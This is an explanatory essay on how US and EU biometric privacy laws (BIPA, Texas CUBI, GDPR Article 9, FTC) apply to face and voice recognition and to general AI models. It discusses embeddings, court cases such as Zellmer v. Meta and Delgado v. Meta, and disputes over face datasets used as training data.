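# What biometric privacy enforcement teaches about limiting what AI models learn about individuals

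## How faces and voices become data, and the laws that govern it

Biometric privacy law governs data that can single out a person by body or voice, such as a fingerprint, an iris scan or the numbers a computer derives from a photograph of a face. The best-known example is the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which Illinois enacted in 2008, when companies were trying out finger scanners in the state's grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. Texas has a similar statute. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes biometric data among the sensitive kinds it protects most strictly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has used its general powers against companies that misused face recognition.

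Legislators in Illinois and Texas wrote their laws with a scanner and a database in mind. A general AI model, which learns from billions of web pages and pictures and can do many tasks, has neither. Yet it may be able to name the person in a photograph, guess facts about them or speak in their voice. Whether laws written for fingerprint scanners and face recognition can limit what such a model learns about a person depends largely on which step of the technology a law applies to.

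### From a photograph to a match

In *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies*, Yew and Xiang (2022) compare BIPA lawsuits with the engineering of the systems at issue and distinguish face recognition from face detection and facial analysis. Detection finds a face and its key points in an image. Analysis estimates demographic traits or emotions. Recognition establishes or verifies who the person is, and it uses detection as its first step.

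Once the software has found a face, it locates landmarks, which are points that mark the eyes, nose and lips. It then aligns the picture by rotating and scaling it so that those points fall in standard positions. Some landmark sets have five points, while others have more than 90 and map the entire face. A neural network then turns the aligned picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, commonly 128 or 512 of them. The lists are similar for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar for pictures of different people. The software compares faces by measuring how close their embeddings are, and no single number in an embedding stands for the width of the nose or the colour of the eyes.

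The system then compares the new embedding with a template, which is an embedding (or a combination of several) that the operator stored earlier under a person's name or account. If their similarity reaches a threshold that somebody has chosen, the system reports a match.

Voices go through much the same process. Software cuts out the silence and converts the sound into a chart of which frequencies are loud at each moment. A neural network then turns the chart into an embedding that depends more on who is speaking than on what they say. A voiceprint is a numerical description of a voice that can distinguish its speaker from other people.

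The usual way to compare two templates is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. In a simplified example with three numbers instead of 512, Ana's template is (1, 2, 2), which has length 3, and a new photograph of her gives (2, 3, 6), which has length 7. The products add up to 2 + 6 + 12 = 20, so the similarity is 20 / (3 × 7), or about 0.95.

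| Photograph | Embedding | Similarity to Ana's template |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, good light | (2, 3, 6) | 0.95 |
| A woman who looks like Ana | (2, 2, 1) | 0.89 |
| Ana, dim light, head turned | (4, 8, 1) | 0.81 |
| A stranger | (8, 4, 1) | 0.67 |

At a threshold of 0.92, the system accepts only the good photograph and misses Ana in dim light. At 0.80 it recognises Ana both times but also accepts the lookalike, and at 0.60 it accepts the stranger too. No threshold gets all four right, because the lookalike scores higher than Ana does in dim light. Better models widen the gap between scores for the right person and scores for other people, but some overlap usually remains, so the operator has to decide whether it is worse to reject the right person or accept the wrong one.

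Larger databases also produce more false matches. If a threshold wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of different people, a phone that checks one face against its owner's template will rarely accept the wrong person. A search of one photograph against a million templates will return about ten wrong people (1,000,000 ÷ 100,000), whether or not the right person is in the database.

### Training a model and enrolling a person

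Training and enrolment both use pictures of people and are easily confused. To train the network, engineers show it many photographs, labelled by which ones show the same person, and adjust its weights until it places pictures of one person close together and pictures of different people apart. Yew and Xiang estimate that most corporate systems use data from hundreds of thousands of people, if not millions. The network learns a general skill at telling faces apart. Its weights contain no separate record for each person in the training set, and the system will not name any of them unless someone also enrols them.

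Enrolment happens after training. The operator runs the finished network over a few pictures of a person and stores the result, called a template, under a name, without changing the network's weights. An operator can enrol someone who never appeared in the training data, and can remove that person by deleting their template. Facebook deleted more than a billion face templates after its $650 million BIPA settlement in 2021, but deleting templates does not, by itself, change the model that computed them.

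The line between a trained model and a database of faces is not perfectly clear. Yew and Xiang point to attacks on some companies' machine learning services that reconstructed a person's face from the training data, given only the person's name. General models blur the line further, because a model trained on captioned photographs can tie a face to a name in its weights, with no enrolment step and no record that anyone could delete. Statutes written with databases in mind are awkward to apply to such a model.

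### What BIPA requires

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* defines a biometric identifier as a "retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand ...", and does not define those terms further. It also covers a separate category, biometric information, which is any information based on an identifier and used to identify an individual, however a company converts or stores it. This can include a fingerprint converted into a string of digits.

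The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) excludes photographs, writing samples, signatures, demographic data, tattoo descriptions and physical descriptions such as height or eye colour from its definition of biometric identifiers. Its definition of biometric information also excludes anything derived from those items, so a company can argue that the law does not cover a face scan made from a photograph. Courts have mostly rejected this argument, reasoning that the scan is itself an identifier, and they have treated both templates and landmarks as scans of face geometry. But the photograph itself remains excluded. In the American Civil Liberties Union's suit against Clearview AI, a company that sells searches of a face database, the court noted that BIPA does not stop the company from collecting or republishing public photographs. The photograph exclusion is probably the most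 important part of the definitions for a model that trains on pictures.

Section 15 sets out the duties of a "private entity", which means any person or company but no government agency.

- Section 15(a): publish a written policy with a retention schedule, and destroy the data once the purpose of collection is met or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes earlier.
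- Section 15(b): before obtaining the data, tell the person in writing that collection is taking place, for what purpose and for how long, and get a written release.
- Section 15(c): do not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data.
- Section 15(d): do not disclose the data without consent, unless the disclosure completes a financial transaction that the person asked for, or a law, warrant or subpoena requires it.
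- Section 15(e): protect the data with the reasonable care usual in the industry, and at least as well as other confidential information.

A written release can be informed written consent, an electronic signature (added in 2024) or, for employees, a release they sign as a condition of employment. An employer may therefore require fingerprint scans if it completes the required paperwork. Section 15(c) has no exception for consent, so on its face it is the strictest of the five subsections.

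The wording also affects who is liable. Section 15(b) covers anyone who collects, buys or "otherwise obtain[s]" the data, while the other four duties apply to those "in possession" of it. Courts have read possession broadly. In *Hazlitt v. Apple*, as Yew and Xiang recount, Apple argued that it did not possess the data because iPhones computed the face templates for its photo albums and kept them on the phone. The federal district court let the claim go ahead because users could not turn the feature off and so did not control the data. Nobody has explained as clearly what it would mean to possess a face that exists only as a faint influence on a model's billions of weights.

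Yew and Xiang mainly criticize BIPA for regulating information without regard to its use. A photo album that groups similar faces and a police search engine need the same release if both compute templates. Because the law is so broad, Google switched off a selfie feature of its Arts & Culture app in Illinois, and Sony does not sell its robot dog Aibo there.

These rules have force because of the private right of action, which lets individuals sue as well as regulators. Writing in 2022, Yew and Xiang described BIPA as the only US biometric privacy law that had one. Any "person aggrieved" can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual loss if that is higher, plus attorneys' fees and possibly an injunction. The fixed amounts are statutory damages, which a defendant owes without proof of loss. Federal courts at one point disagreed over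 whether a violation alone is enough of an injury to sue in federal court. A district court dismissed *Rivera v. Google*, about face grouping in Google Photos, because it saw no harm apart from a risk of identity theft. But the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Patel v. Facebook* that the violation itself injures a person's privacy.

Because the statute allowed damages "for each violation", a worker who scanned a finger 500 times in a year could once, in principle, claim $500,000 at the lower rate. An August 2024 amendment made repeated collection from one person by one method a single violation with at most one recovery, and did the same for repeated disclosure to the same recipient. On 1 April 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, the Seventh Circuit applied that limit to lawsuits that were already pending. It reasoned that the amendment changed only the remedy and not what counts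 as a breach, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). Vedder's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the ruling, describes it as a significant victory for defendants, who might otherwise have faced crippling awards.

Some of BIPA's exemptions are broad. The law does not apply to financial institutions subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, to contractors while they work for state or local government, or to information that a health care provider captures from a patient. A company that runs face recognition for an Illinois police department may therefore be exempt.

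### Texas, Europe and the Federal Trade Commission

The Texas Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act (CUBI) covers almost the same identifiers as BIPA but has no list of exclusions. The law, part of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*, forbids anyone to capture an identifier for a commercial purpose without telling the person and getting consent, which need not be in writing. The company must destroy the data within a year after the purpose for capturing it expires. Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

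Since January 2026, CUBI has not applied to training or developing AI models unless someone uses a system to identify a particular person, a change that mostly favours developers. The exemption roughly follows the distinction between training and enrolment. A developer may compute face geometry from a million pictures to build a model without meeting the consent rule, but the rule applies again when someone uses the model to identify a particular person. If the developer later puts the same identifiers to another commercial use that the exemptions do not cover, the rules on possession and destruction also apply again, along with the penalties.

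The same amendment deals with scraping. Having a person's picture on the internet does not by itself count as notice and consent, unless that person made it public. This protects someone whose friend posted the photograph, but it gives much less protection to people who post their own, as most people on social media do.

Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", with exceptions that include explicit consent and data that a person has manifestly made public. *Protecting Persona Biometric Data* (Hogenhout and Wangmo, 2025) also lists employment law, vital interests and substantial public interest. A folder of holiday pictures is not biometric data in this sense until someone processes the faces technically to identify people, so the European rule depends on purpose in a way that Illinois law does not. National data protection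 authorities enforce Article 9.

The FTC has no biometric statute, but Section 5 of the FTC Act lets it act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, so a company that never promised to ask for consent and never hid what it was doing may not have deceived anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC's ban on face recognition at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which Hogenhout and Wangmo mention, rested on unfairness. The agency has also ordered companies to delete models built with data they should not have had.

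| Law | Who enforces it | Consent | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPA | Any aggrieved person, in court | Written release before collection | $1,000 or $5,000, or actual loss if higher; fees; injunctions |
| CUBI | Texas attorney general | Notice and consent before capture; none for most AI training since 2026 | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| GDPR Article 9 | National authorities; individuals can claim compensation | Explicit consent, unless another exception applies | Fines up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; orders to stop or erase |
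| FTC Act, section 5 | FTC | None as such; the company must not mislead | Binding orders, including deletion; fines mainly for breaking an earlier order |

The European row may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would add grounds for using sensitive data in AI development and for verifying identity by biometrics. The Council, which represents the member states, settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that this position would allow sensitive data in biometric verification and AI training, subject to safeguards. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that companies could train on ordinary personal data without consent, on the basis of their "legitimate interest", though people would keep a right to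 object. None of this is law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the institutions will then negotiate.

The campaign group noyb, which has brought many GDPR complaints, argues in *AI* (2026) that the Council text would make nearly any use of personal data lawful if it happens "in the context of AI", including data about people who were never customers of an AI company. That is an advocate's reading, and noyb acknowledges that the text refers to the right to object. But that right may offer little protection here because, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a model after training.

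### Identifying, profiling and imitating

What a general model can do with knowledge of a person falls under three abilities, and the laws fit them unevenly.

BIPA, CUBI and Article 9 were written to cover identification, which means saying who someone is. They clearly cover a company that builds templates of strangers, unless an exemption applies. It is less clear whether they cover a chat model that names the person in a snapshot. Like a recognition system, the model converts the picture into numbers, but it does so for everything in the frame and doesn't compare the result with a stored template. Whether this is a "scan of face geometry" under BIPA is an open question. In Texas, the purpose of the deployment would matter more than the mechanism, and a developer could argue that its product is for describing pictures.

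Profiling means inferring facts about a person, such as age, mood, religion or home town, and it doesn't require a name. Yew and Xiang note that facial landmarks alone, which may not capture anyone's identity, are enough to infer emotions. BIPA may still apply if a system scans a face to make the inference, but the inference itself closely resembles the demographic data and physical descriptions that the act excludes. A model that guesses someone's politics from their writing uses no biometric data at all. Article 9 is broader because its ban also covers data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data about health or sex life.

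Imitation means producing a likeness of a person's face or voice. Voice cloning systems often take a short recording, compute an embedding of the speaker that is very close to a voiceprint, and generate new speech to fit it. BIPA's consent rule might apply to the embedding, but a synthetic recording is not on the law's list of identifiers, however convincing it sounds. CUBI's exemption for AI training also seems to cover cloning models, since they don't identify anyone. An image generator that draws a well-known politician from the name alone does not scan the politician's face when it does so. Any collection of that politician's face geometry would have happened earlier, during training, and may not have happened at all.

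## Which data count as biometric

BIPA protects a face scan or a voice sample only if it is a biometric identifier or biometric information, and several of the largest suits have depended on whether the data met that definition. Lawyers and judges have read "biometric identifier" in three ways. On the broadest reading, any data of a kind listed in the statute count, even if they could not identify anyone. On the narrowest, the company must actually have identified somebody. Most federal courts take a middle position and ask whether the data could identify a person. That test leaves open how much other data, software and effort can be assumed when deciding whether identification is possible. For AI models, that question probably matters more than the choice among the three readings.

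### Scans made from photographs

BIPA excludes photographs, so companies argued early on that the law did not cover their software because it had scanned a picture and not a person. The Northern District of Illinois responded to this defence in full in *Rivera v. Google, Inc* (2017), a case about Google Photos that another ruling later ended for lack of harm. Lindabeth Rivera had no Google Photos account. According to her complaint, a user of the service took about eleven pictures of her in Illinois, the phone uploaded them automatically, and Google scanned each one to make a face template. Google argued that, because of the exclusion, only a scan made in person could count under BIPA.

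Judge Edmond Chang rejected the in-person argument. An identifier is a set of measurements of a body part, regardless of the method or medium, so a fingerprint counts whether it is in ink or a digital image. Without the separate category of biometric information, a company could arguably escape the act by converting a scan into a mathematical representation or a serial number. Fortune (2017) reported that the judge in a case against the photo service Shutterfly also rejected the in-person argument. There too, the plaintiff had never used the service.

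So the law applies when a company scans a photograph. The law firm ZwillGen's *Face the Facts* (2018) explains that another non-user, Gullen, sued Facebook over a single photograph on an organisation's page and lost because Facebook had never scanned the photograph.

In *Rivera*, Judge Chang described identifiers in one place as measurements that "can be used to identify a person" and in another as measurements "used to identify a person". Rivera alleged that Google used the templates to group pictures of the same face, so the claim fit both wordings. The difference mattered more in 2023, when YouTube argued that the data from its Face Blur and Thumbnail Generator tools could not identify the people in uploaded videos. Maatman and Zmick, lawyers at Duane Morris, recount that the court found this point "not well taken" and went back to the statute's list of identifiers. This broad reading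 let a claim proceed over Face Blur, a tool for hiding faces.

### The face signature in Zellmer v. Meta

A year later, the Ninth Circuit rejected the broad reading in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook. His friends uploaded photographs of him, and Facebook ran them through Tag Suggestions, a feature that proposed names for the people in a picture.

The software followed the usual four stages of face recognition. Detection cropped any faces in the picture, and alignment standardised each crop, though not always successfully. Representation turned the aligned crop into an embedding, which Facebook called a face signature. Classification compared the signature with stored templates. The signature existed for a tiny fraction of a second before the software deleted it, whether or not it found a match.

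Facebook made templates only for its users and compared each signature only with the templates of users who had turned on face recognition and were connected to the uploader. Zellmer had no template, so the software could not correctly match him to one.

The district court ruled for Meta because it thought requiring Facebook to get consent from total strangers would be unreasonable. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. Section 15(b) forbids companies to collect "a person's or a customer's" biometric data without consent. Because it covers persons as well as customers, it protects people who have no relationship with the company. A company that scans strangers' faces therefore cannot argue in its defense that it had no way to reach them.

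Zellmer still lost, because the judges held that the ordinary meaning of "identifier", something that identifies, limits the statutory list. They relied on *Bond v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court declined to treat a woman who had put irritant chemicals on a rival's door knob as a user of chemical weapons, although the chemicals fitted the statutory definition. They also noted that everything on BIPA's list is unique to a person and that the neighbouring definitions refer to identifying people. Data must therefore be on the list and also be able to identify someone, so a scan of face geometry that can't identify anyone falls outside the act.

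The evidence on whether Facebook's signatures could identify Zellmer strongly favored Meta. Meta filed a declaration by a product manager, Gary McCoy, who stated that the numbers do not correspond to eyes, noses or the distances between them, that nobody can reverse-engineer them, and that Facebook does not save them. Zellmer replied that a signature could predict age and gender, that the software set a "recognizable indicator" for his face, and that it recorded the coordinates of the face within the photograph. The court answered that gender only halves the pool of candidates, that the indicator shows only that a picture contains a usable face, and that the coordinates give the face's size. It found nothing for a jury to decide. However, it limited this conclusion to the record before it, and in a footnote it left undecided whether making a signature and deleting it almost at once counts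 as collecting it.

The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* criticises the ruling for confusing "identify" with "can be used to identify". The judges seem to require that a signature identify a person on its own, a test that very few kinds of data would pass. Facebook could, for example, combine a stranger's signature with the caption a friend wrote under the picture. The blog also points out that the court refused to let the burden on Meta decide whether non-users have rights, but relied on that burden when it defined "identifier".

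A rough calculation supports the blog's point about combined data. Suppose that gender and an age band together narrow a population to a sixteenth of its size. Among the nearly 13 million residents of Illinois, about 800,000 people would match, and the court is right that this identifies nobody. But Facebook knew who uploaded the photo. Among 200 people the uploader knows, about a dozen would match, and a caption may be enough to identify the right one.

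### Apple's faceprints

The Ninth Circuit took its test from *Hazlitt v. Apple Inc*, a 2020 Southern District of Illinois ruling on the iPhone's Photos app that the Seventh Circuit vacated on other grounds. The app groups faces, and the phone's owner can type a name under each one. Apple argued that its scans came from photographs, had no link to identifiable individuals, and did not serve to identify anyone. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel held that the word "identifier" covers data that could identify a person, whatever the company does with them. The Ninth Circuit wrote in *Zellmer* that where a company makes no attempt to identify anyone from its scans, "BIPA applies if it could," a phrase that later courts quote.

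The facts differ materially from Zellmer's because Apple's software keeps its embeddings, and users supply the labels by typing names, as an operator would at enrolment.

The suit against Apple is still pending. Judge Rosenstengel certified three classes of users on 5 June 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit*, 2026), and the Seventh Circuit then refused to hear Apple's appeal against certification (Young, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, 2026). Techlicious put the number of affected users at about 6.5 million. At $5,000 each, that gives the $32.5 billion in the headlines, and at the rate for negligence it would be $6.5 billion.

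On 30 September 2026 the judge denied most of Apple's motion for summary judgment, a request to decide a case without a trial. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two central facts are undisputed: Apple published no retention policy for the feature and obtained no written consent in Illinois. Apple won only on "face crops", the cut-out pictures of faces, which removed the class whose claim rested on them. The judge did not rule that Apple is liable. It is now a question of fact whether the faceprints, which are lists of 128 numbers, are scans of face geometry and whether they can identify a person.

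A company can also win without a court answering those questions if it does not control the data. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) describes *G.T. v. Samsung*, in which users complained that the Gallery app on their phones made face templates. The Seventh Circuit assumed, without deciding, that the templates were biometric. It still ruled for Samsung, because the users had not plausibly alleged that the templates left their phones or that Samsung could access, change or use them. Apple is in a weaker position for faceprints that it syncs to its own servers. Apple says end-to-end encryption keeps it from reading them, but Rijo explains that, in the judge's view, Apple still controls them because it can lock, move or delete them. Whether Apple controls faceprints that stay on the device remains a question of fact.

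### Voice recordings that Meta could analyse

Natalie Delgado, an Illinois Facebook user, dictated messages, sent voice recordings and made calls through Messenger. She sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had collected her voiceprint without her consent. Meta replied that it had only recordings and had never used them to identify her.

Judge Susan Illston of the federal court in San Francisco has sided with Delgado on this point at each stage so far. In 2024 she refused to dismiss the main claims. MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that she described recordings "which may be used to identify a person" as more than mere recordings. In a later dispute over evidence, Meta wanted to answer only about technology that it had "set up" for the voices of Illinois users. Her January 2025 order in the Northern District of California's *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc*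 required Meta to answer about what its technology could do, whether or not Meta had set it up for that purpose.

In May 2026 the judge denied Meta summary judgment, and she unsealed the decision in June, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg summarises her reasoning. Whether Meta had used the voice data to identify Delgado did not matter, because "BIPA applies if it could." Delgado had produced evidence that Meta could connect recordings with people through account links and through systems that match data by probability. The judge also rejected Meta's argument that no voiceprint exists until a user formally enrols, but she declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

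The link between a voice recording and a user's account is weaker evidence that the recording is biometric than it looks. The login shows who is probably speaking without any analysis of the voice, just as it would show who probably wrote a typed message. The link matters because it labels the recordings, and an operator needs labelled samples to build a voice template. A company that holds such recordings only has to compute the template to enrol the speaker.

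Meta objected to this step and in June asked for permission to appeal immediately. According to MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026), Meta framed the issue as whether a recording is a voiceprint merely because a company could convert it into a different kind of data which, with still more data, could identify the speaker. Judge Illston refused the request in July. She held that *Zellmer* had already supplied the controlling standard, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026).

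Meta's objection has some force. An unscanned photograph is not a face scan just because software could scan it, and Gullen lost on that ground. But BIPA expressly excludes photographs and not sound recordings, so the argument that data count because software could scan them is easier to make for a voice recording than for a photograph.

*Zellmer* and *Delgado* use the same words but differ on whether to take the company's existing system as given. In *Zellmer*, the Ninth Circuit asked whether Tag Suggestions could identify Zellmer as it actually ran, with no template for him and his signature deleted immediately. It did not ask whether Facebook could have kept the signature and matched it later. In *Delgado*, Judge Illston would not take Meta's system as given, at least when she decided what evidence Meta had to produce. A company can satisfy the Ninth Circuit's version of the test through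 the design of its product, but it is much harder to satisfy a version that counts everything a company with Meta's engineers could do.

### Turning an embedding back into a face

No one in *Zellmer* rebutted McCoy's statement that a face signature cannot be reverse-engineered, and Apple makes a similar claim about its faceprints. The claim is true in the strict sense that nobody can recover the original picture, with its lighting, background and haircut, from an embedding. An aligned colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels holds 37,632 numbers, while an embedding holds 128 or 512, so very many pictures produce nearly the same embedding.

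An attacker does not need the original, though, only a picture of a face that the system matches to the same person. Computer scientists have worked on making such pictures since about 2016. One common method takes a recognition network *f*, which turns a picture into an embedding, and trains a second network *g* to turn embeddings back into pictures. The researcher runs many faces through *f*, gives each embedding *e* to *g*, and adjusts *g* so that its picture, passed through *f* again, produces an embedding close to *e*, with the cosine similarity cos(*f*(*g*(*e*)), *e*) as near to 1 as possible. In published experiments the resulting pictures have often passed the recognition system's own check, and many also look like the person. The attack is easier for someone who has the recognition network or can send it pictures, and harder if the operator encrypts the embeddings or keeps the network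 secret. In 2017, Judge Chang noted a related problem in a footnote in *Rivera*, citing a news report on reverse-engineered irises that fooled eye scanners.

Embeddings are therefore not always irreversible, and a plaintiff with an expert witness could probably create the factual dispute that Zellmer could not. Deleting them after a fraction of a second is a better defence, because an attacker then has nothing to reverse.

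Whether an embedding can be reversed is also the wrong test, because recognition only compares embeddings and works even if nobody can reverse them. McCoy reasoned that non-users' faces are anonymous to Facebook because nobody can reverse the embeddings, but the actual reason was that Facebook stored no named template to compare them with.

### What "face geometry" means

Engineers and courts also mean different things by face geometry. Yew and Xiang found, before *Zellmer*, that courts treated landmarks and templates alike, so whether a scan could actually identify anyone had hardly mattered. Their example is TikTok, which argued that its landmarks only located facial features and revealed demographic patterns, and could not identify people. TikTok settled before a court examined the argument. Shutterfly likewise claimed that its face grouping was anonymous and settled for $6.75 million.

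Landmarks are plainly geometry, but they generally identify people less well than templates do. Head position and expression move them, and after alignment a set of five points sits close to the standard positions for everyone. Embeddings identify people very well but contain no explicit distances. Early complaints obscured this difference. According to a ruling on Justia, plaintiffs described Facebook's templates as based on measures like the distance between a person's eyes, nose and ears. McCoy's declaration relied on the difference. If a court read "scan of face geometry" literally, the act would cover landmarks but not embeddings, even though embeddings identify people better. The capability test avoids this problem for landmarks because it would exclude most of them. To cover embeddings, a court must also accept that a scan of face geometry need not output any geometry.

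Yew and Xiang also describe a perverse effect of treating facial landmarks as identifiers. Researchers blurred the faces in ImageNet, a large public image collection, to protect the people pictured. They found the faces with an Amazon service that detects eyes, noses and mouths. If the locations of those features are biometric identifiers, a company that blurs faces for privacy might first need a written release from everyone pictured. The suit over YouTube's Face Blur tool shows that this worry was realistic.

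### Three hard cases

A text-to-speech model that can clone a voice often works from a speaker embedding, a vector that represents the voice. In many systems, a separate network called the speaker encoder computes the embedding. Developers often train this encoder to tell speakers apart, so two embeddings from one person will be close. Such an embedding could identify its speaker under *Hazlitt* even if the developer uses it only to make audio. Other systems learn the embedding along with the rest of the model, and it may reflect accent, pace or microphone quality as much as identity.

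An expert can test whether a model's vectors identify speakers by taking fresh recordings of a few hundred people, computing the vectors, and counting how often the nearest one belongs to the same speaker. A result near chance would support a *Zellmer* defence, and a result near that of a purpose-built recogniser would mostly defeat it. If users run a downloaded model on their own computers, the developer can also cite *Samsung* to deny that it controls the data. Some of these arguments will probably come up in the series of voice suits that plaintiffs brought in 2026, including Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026).

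An image encoder, the part of a chat model that takes in pictures, is harder to classify because it typically turns the whole scene into vectors with no separate step for faces. A developer can argue that, as in Gullen's case, no face scan took place. But if the model can name a famous politician from a portrait, the vectors must contain enough information about the face to identify the politician, unless the model relies on other clues, such as a flag or a podium. The same encoder's vectors may not identify a private person whom no caption in the training data named. The software would then produce biometric identifiers of some people but not others, which would make class actions difficult because a class needs a common answer. Requiring the chat model to decline to name people would not help the developer much here, since the test is whether the data could be used to identify someone.

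A chatbot with ordinary web search tools may identify a person without biometric data, and may be better at naming strangers than systems that hold such data. Given a photograph of a runner, it can read the number on the shirt, find the race results and return a name. No sensible version of the capability test covers this, because the chatbot used nothing on BIPA's list to identify the runner. The answer changes if the chatbot sends the photograph to a face search service, which scans the runner's face geometry, computes an embedding and compares it with millions of others. The dispute would then be over whether the chatbot's operator has "otherwise obtain[ed]" the scan.

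### Whether the data identify or the system does

There is a good case for treating identifiability as a property of the data rather than of the whole system that holds it. According to the Southern District of Illinois, the state legislature worried that people cannot change compromised biometrics, and a company that cannot link an embedding to a person today may be able to do so once it acquires a list of names. Section 15(b) also requires the release before collection. If identifiability depended on the whole system, a company could lawfully compute and keep strangers' embeddings in January and obtain their names in June, when it would be too late for anyone to consent before collection.

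A face embedding of 128 numbers cannot identify anyone without the network that made it and at least one other embedding with a name attached. Zellmer's face signature and that of a friend with a Facebook account came from the same network and had the same form. Facebook could identify only the friend, because it held the friend's template. The Ninth Circuit stated its conclusion as a fact about face signatures, but the strongest support for it is what Facebook stored.

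The system view seems closer to the truth, but as Meta argued in *Delgado*, it has no clear limit, since with enough other data nearly any recording could identify its speaker. American courts could borrow a limit from European law. A recital to the GDPR counts only the means of identification that someone is "reasonably likely" to use. Courts applying BIPA would then ask whether the holder could use measurements of a face or voice to single out the person, with the software and records that it has or could readily get. The runner's shirt number fails that test because it is not a measurement of the body. Apple's stored faceprints, which are stored with names that users typed, probably pass it, although Apple might still win on the question of control.

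*Zellmer* is a closer case on this test than the opinion suggests. Facebook had the network, the captions and the uploader's list of friends, so its inability to identify Zellmer was partly a result of how it chose to run the product. Deletion tips the balance in Facebook's favour, though the court mentioned it without relying on it. A company can prove that it deletes data, and a developer whose image encoder discards its vectors after each answer could make the same defence. That defence would not cover any face scans the developer ran and kept to build its training set.

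## Suits over face photographs used as training data

The nearest precedent for a lawsuit over AI training is a group of suits about Diversity in Faces, a dataset that IBM gave to outside researchers in early 2019. The pictures came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, published about 100 million photographs that people had uploaded over the previous ten years. Face recognition worked well on light-skinned men and worse on women and people with darker skin, so IBM's researchers took a million of the photographs to develop a way to measure how varied a set of faces was.

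The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Microsoft's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2022) gives the fullest account of what happened next. The IBM team applied ten "facial coding schemes" to the pictures. Some measured distances and ratios between parts of the head, while others recorded symmetry, skin colour, pose, or a predicted age and gender. IBM sent these annotations and links to the photographs free to researchers who filled in a questionnaire and promised to use the data only for non-commercial research and not to identify anyone.

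The dataset included at least 61 of the nearly 19,000 public photographs that Steven Vance had posted on Flickr, along with 24 of Tim Janecyk's 1,669. Both men live in Illinois. Janecyk photographed people on the streets of Chicago and did not know who most of them were. He sued IBM in early 2020, and later that year he and Vance sued Microsoft, Amazon, Google and FaceFirst, a face recognition company, for obtaining the dataset.

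The claim against IBM was the most direct, since IBM had made the measurements. IBM argued that BIPA's exclusion of photographs protected it. Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld* reports that Judge Charles Kocoras rejected this argument in September 2020 and thought it too early to decide whether the conduct had taken place in Illinois. The plaintiffs dropped the case in May 2023 and the FaceFirst suit that October, both "with prejudice", meaning they cannot bring them again, according to a court brief by Google (2024). No court ruled on whether a company that scans Illinois residents' faces in New York, as IBM did, breaks Illinois law.

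### Whether a download counts as obtaining

Microsoft and Amazon had received IBM's measurements without taking any of their own. Judge James Robart in Seattle, who heard both cases, gave "otherwise obtain" in section 15(b) its ordinary meaning. In March 2021 he held that the plaintiffs had a claim if, as they alleged, the companies had downloaded the data from IBM and trained algorithms on it, even though neither company had dealt with the people pictured (Biometric Update, *Biometric training data privacy suit to go ahead*).

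The companies later objected that nobody could notify a million unidentified people, let alone collect releases from them. Perkins Coie, which represented Google in the parallel suit, describes this argument in *Amazon and Microsoft Win Summary Judgment in Illinois BIPA Lawsuits*. Judge Robart did not have to rule on it. The Ninth Circuit's later ruling in *Zellmer* that BIPA protects strangers as well as customers weakens the argument.

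This step helps plaintiffs less when the training set contains only photographs. The Diversity in Faces dataset was arguably biometric because IBM had added facial measurements, but plain photographs are not biometric until someone scans the faces in them.

Even IBM's measurements might have failed the identifiability test, though Judge Robart did not decide the question. Michele Merler, one of the IBM researchers, called them "purely descriptive". The plaintiffs alleged that a recipient could follow a link back to the Flickr user who uploaded the picture, and sometimes to where it was taken. But the Flickr account belongs to the photographer, so the links for Janecyk's street pictures would lead to Janecyk rather than to the people in them.

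### Whether a better product is a profit

Vance and Janecyk also sued under section 15(c), which bans selling or otherwise profiting from biometric data. They alleged that the dataset had improved the defendants' face recognition and so made their products more valuable. In April 2021 Judge Robart dismissed this claim against Microsoft and allowed it against Amazon.

In the Microsoft case, he reasoned that the legislature had wanted to prevent a market in biometric data, not to stop all use of biometric technology. On his reading, a company breaches the clause if it hands the data over or sells something made up of the data. The plaintiffs had alleged only that the data improved Microsoft's products, not that anyone could get at the data through them. He gave them leave to amend the claim, but they did not.

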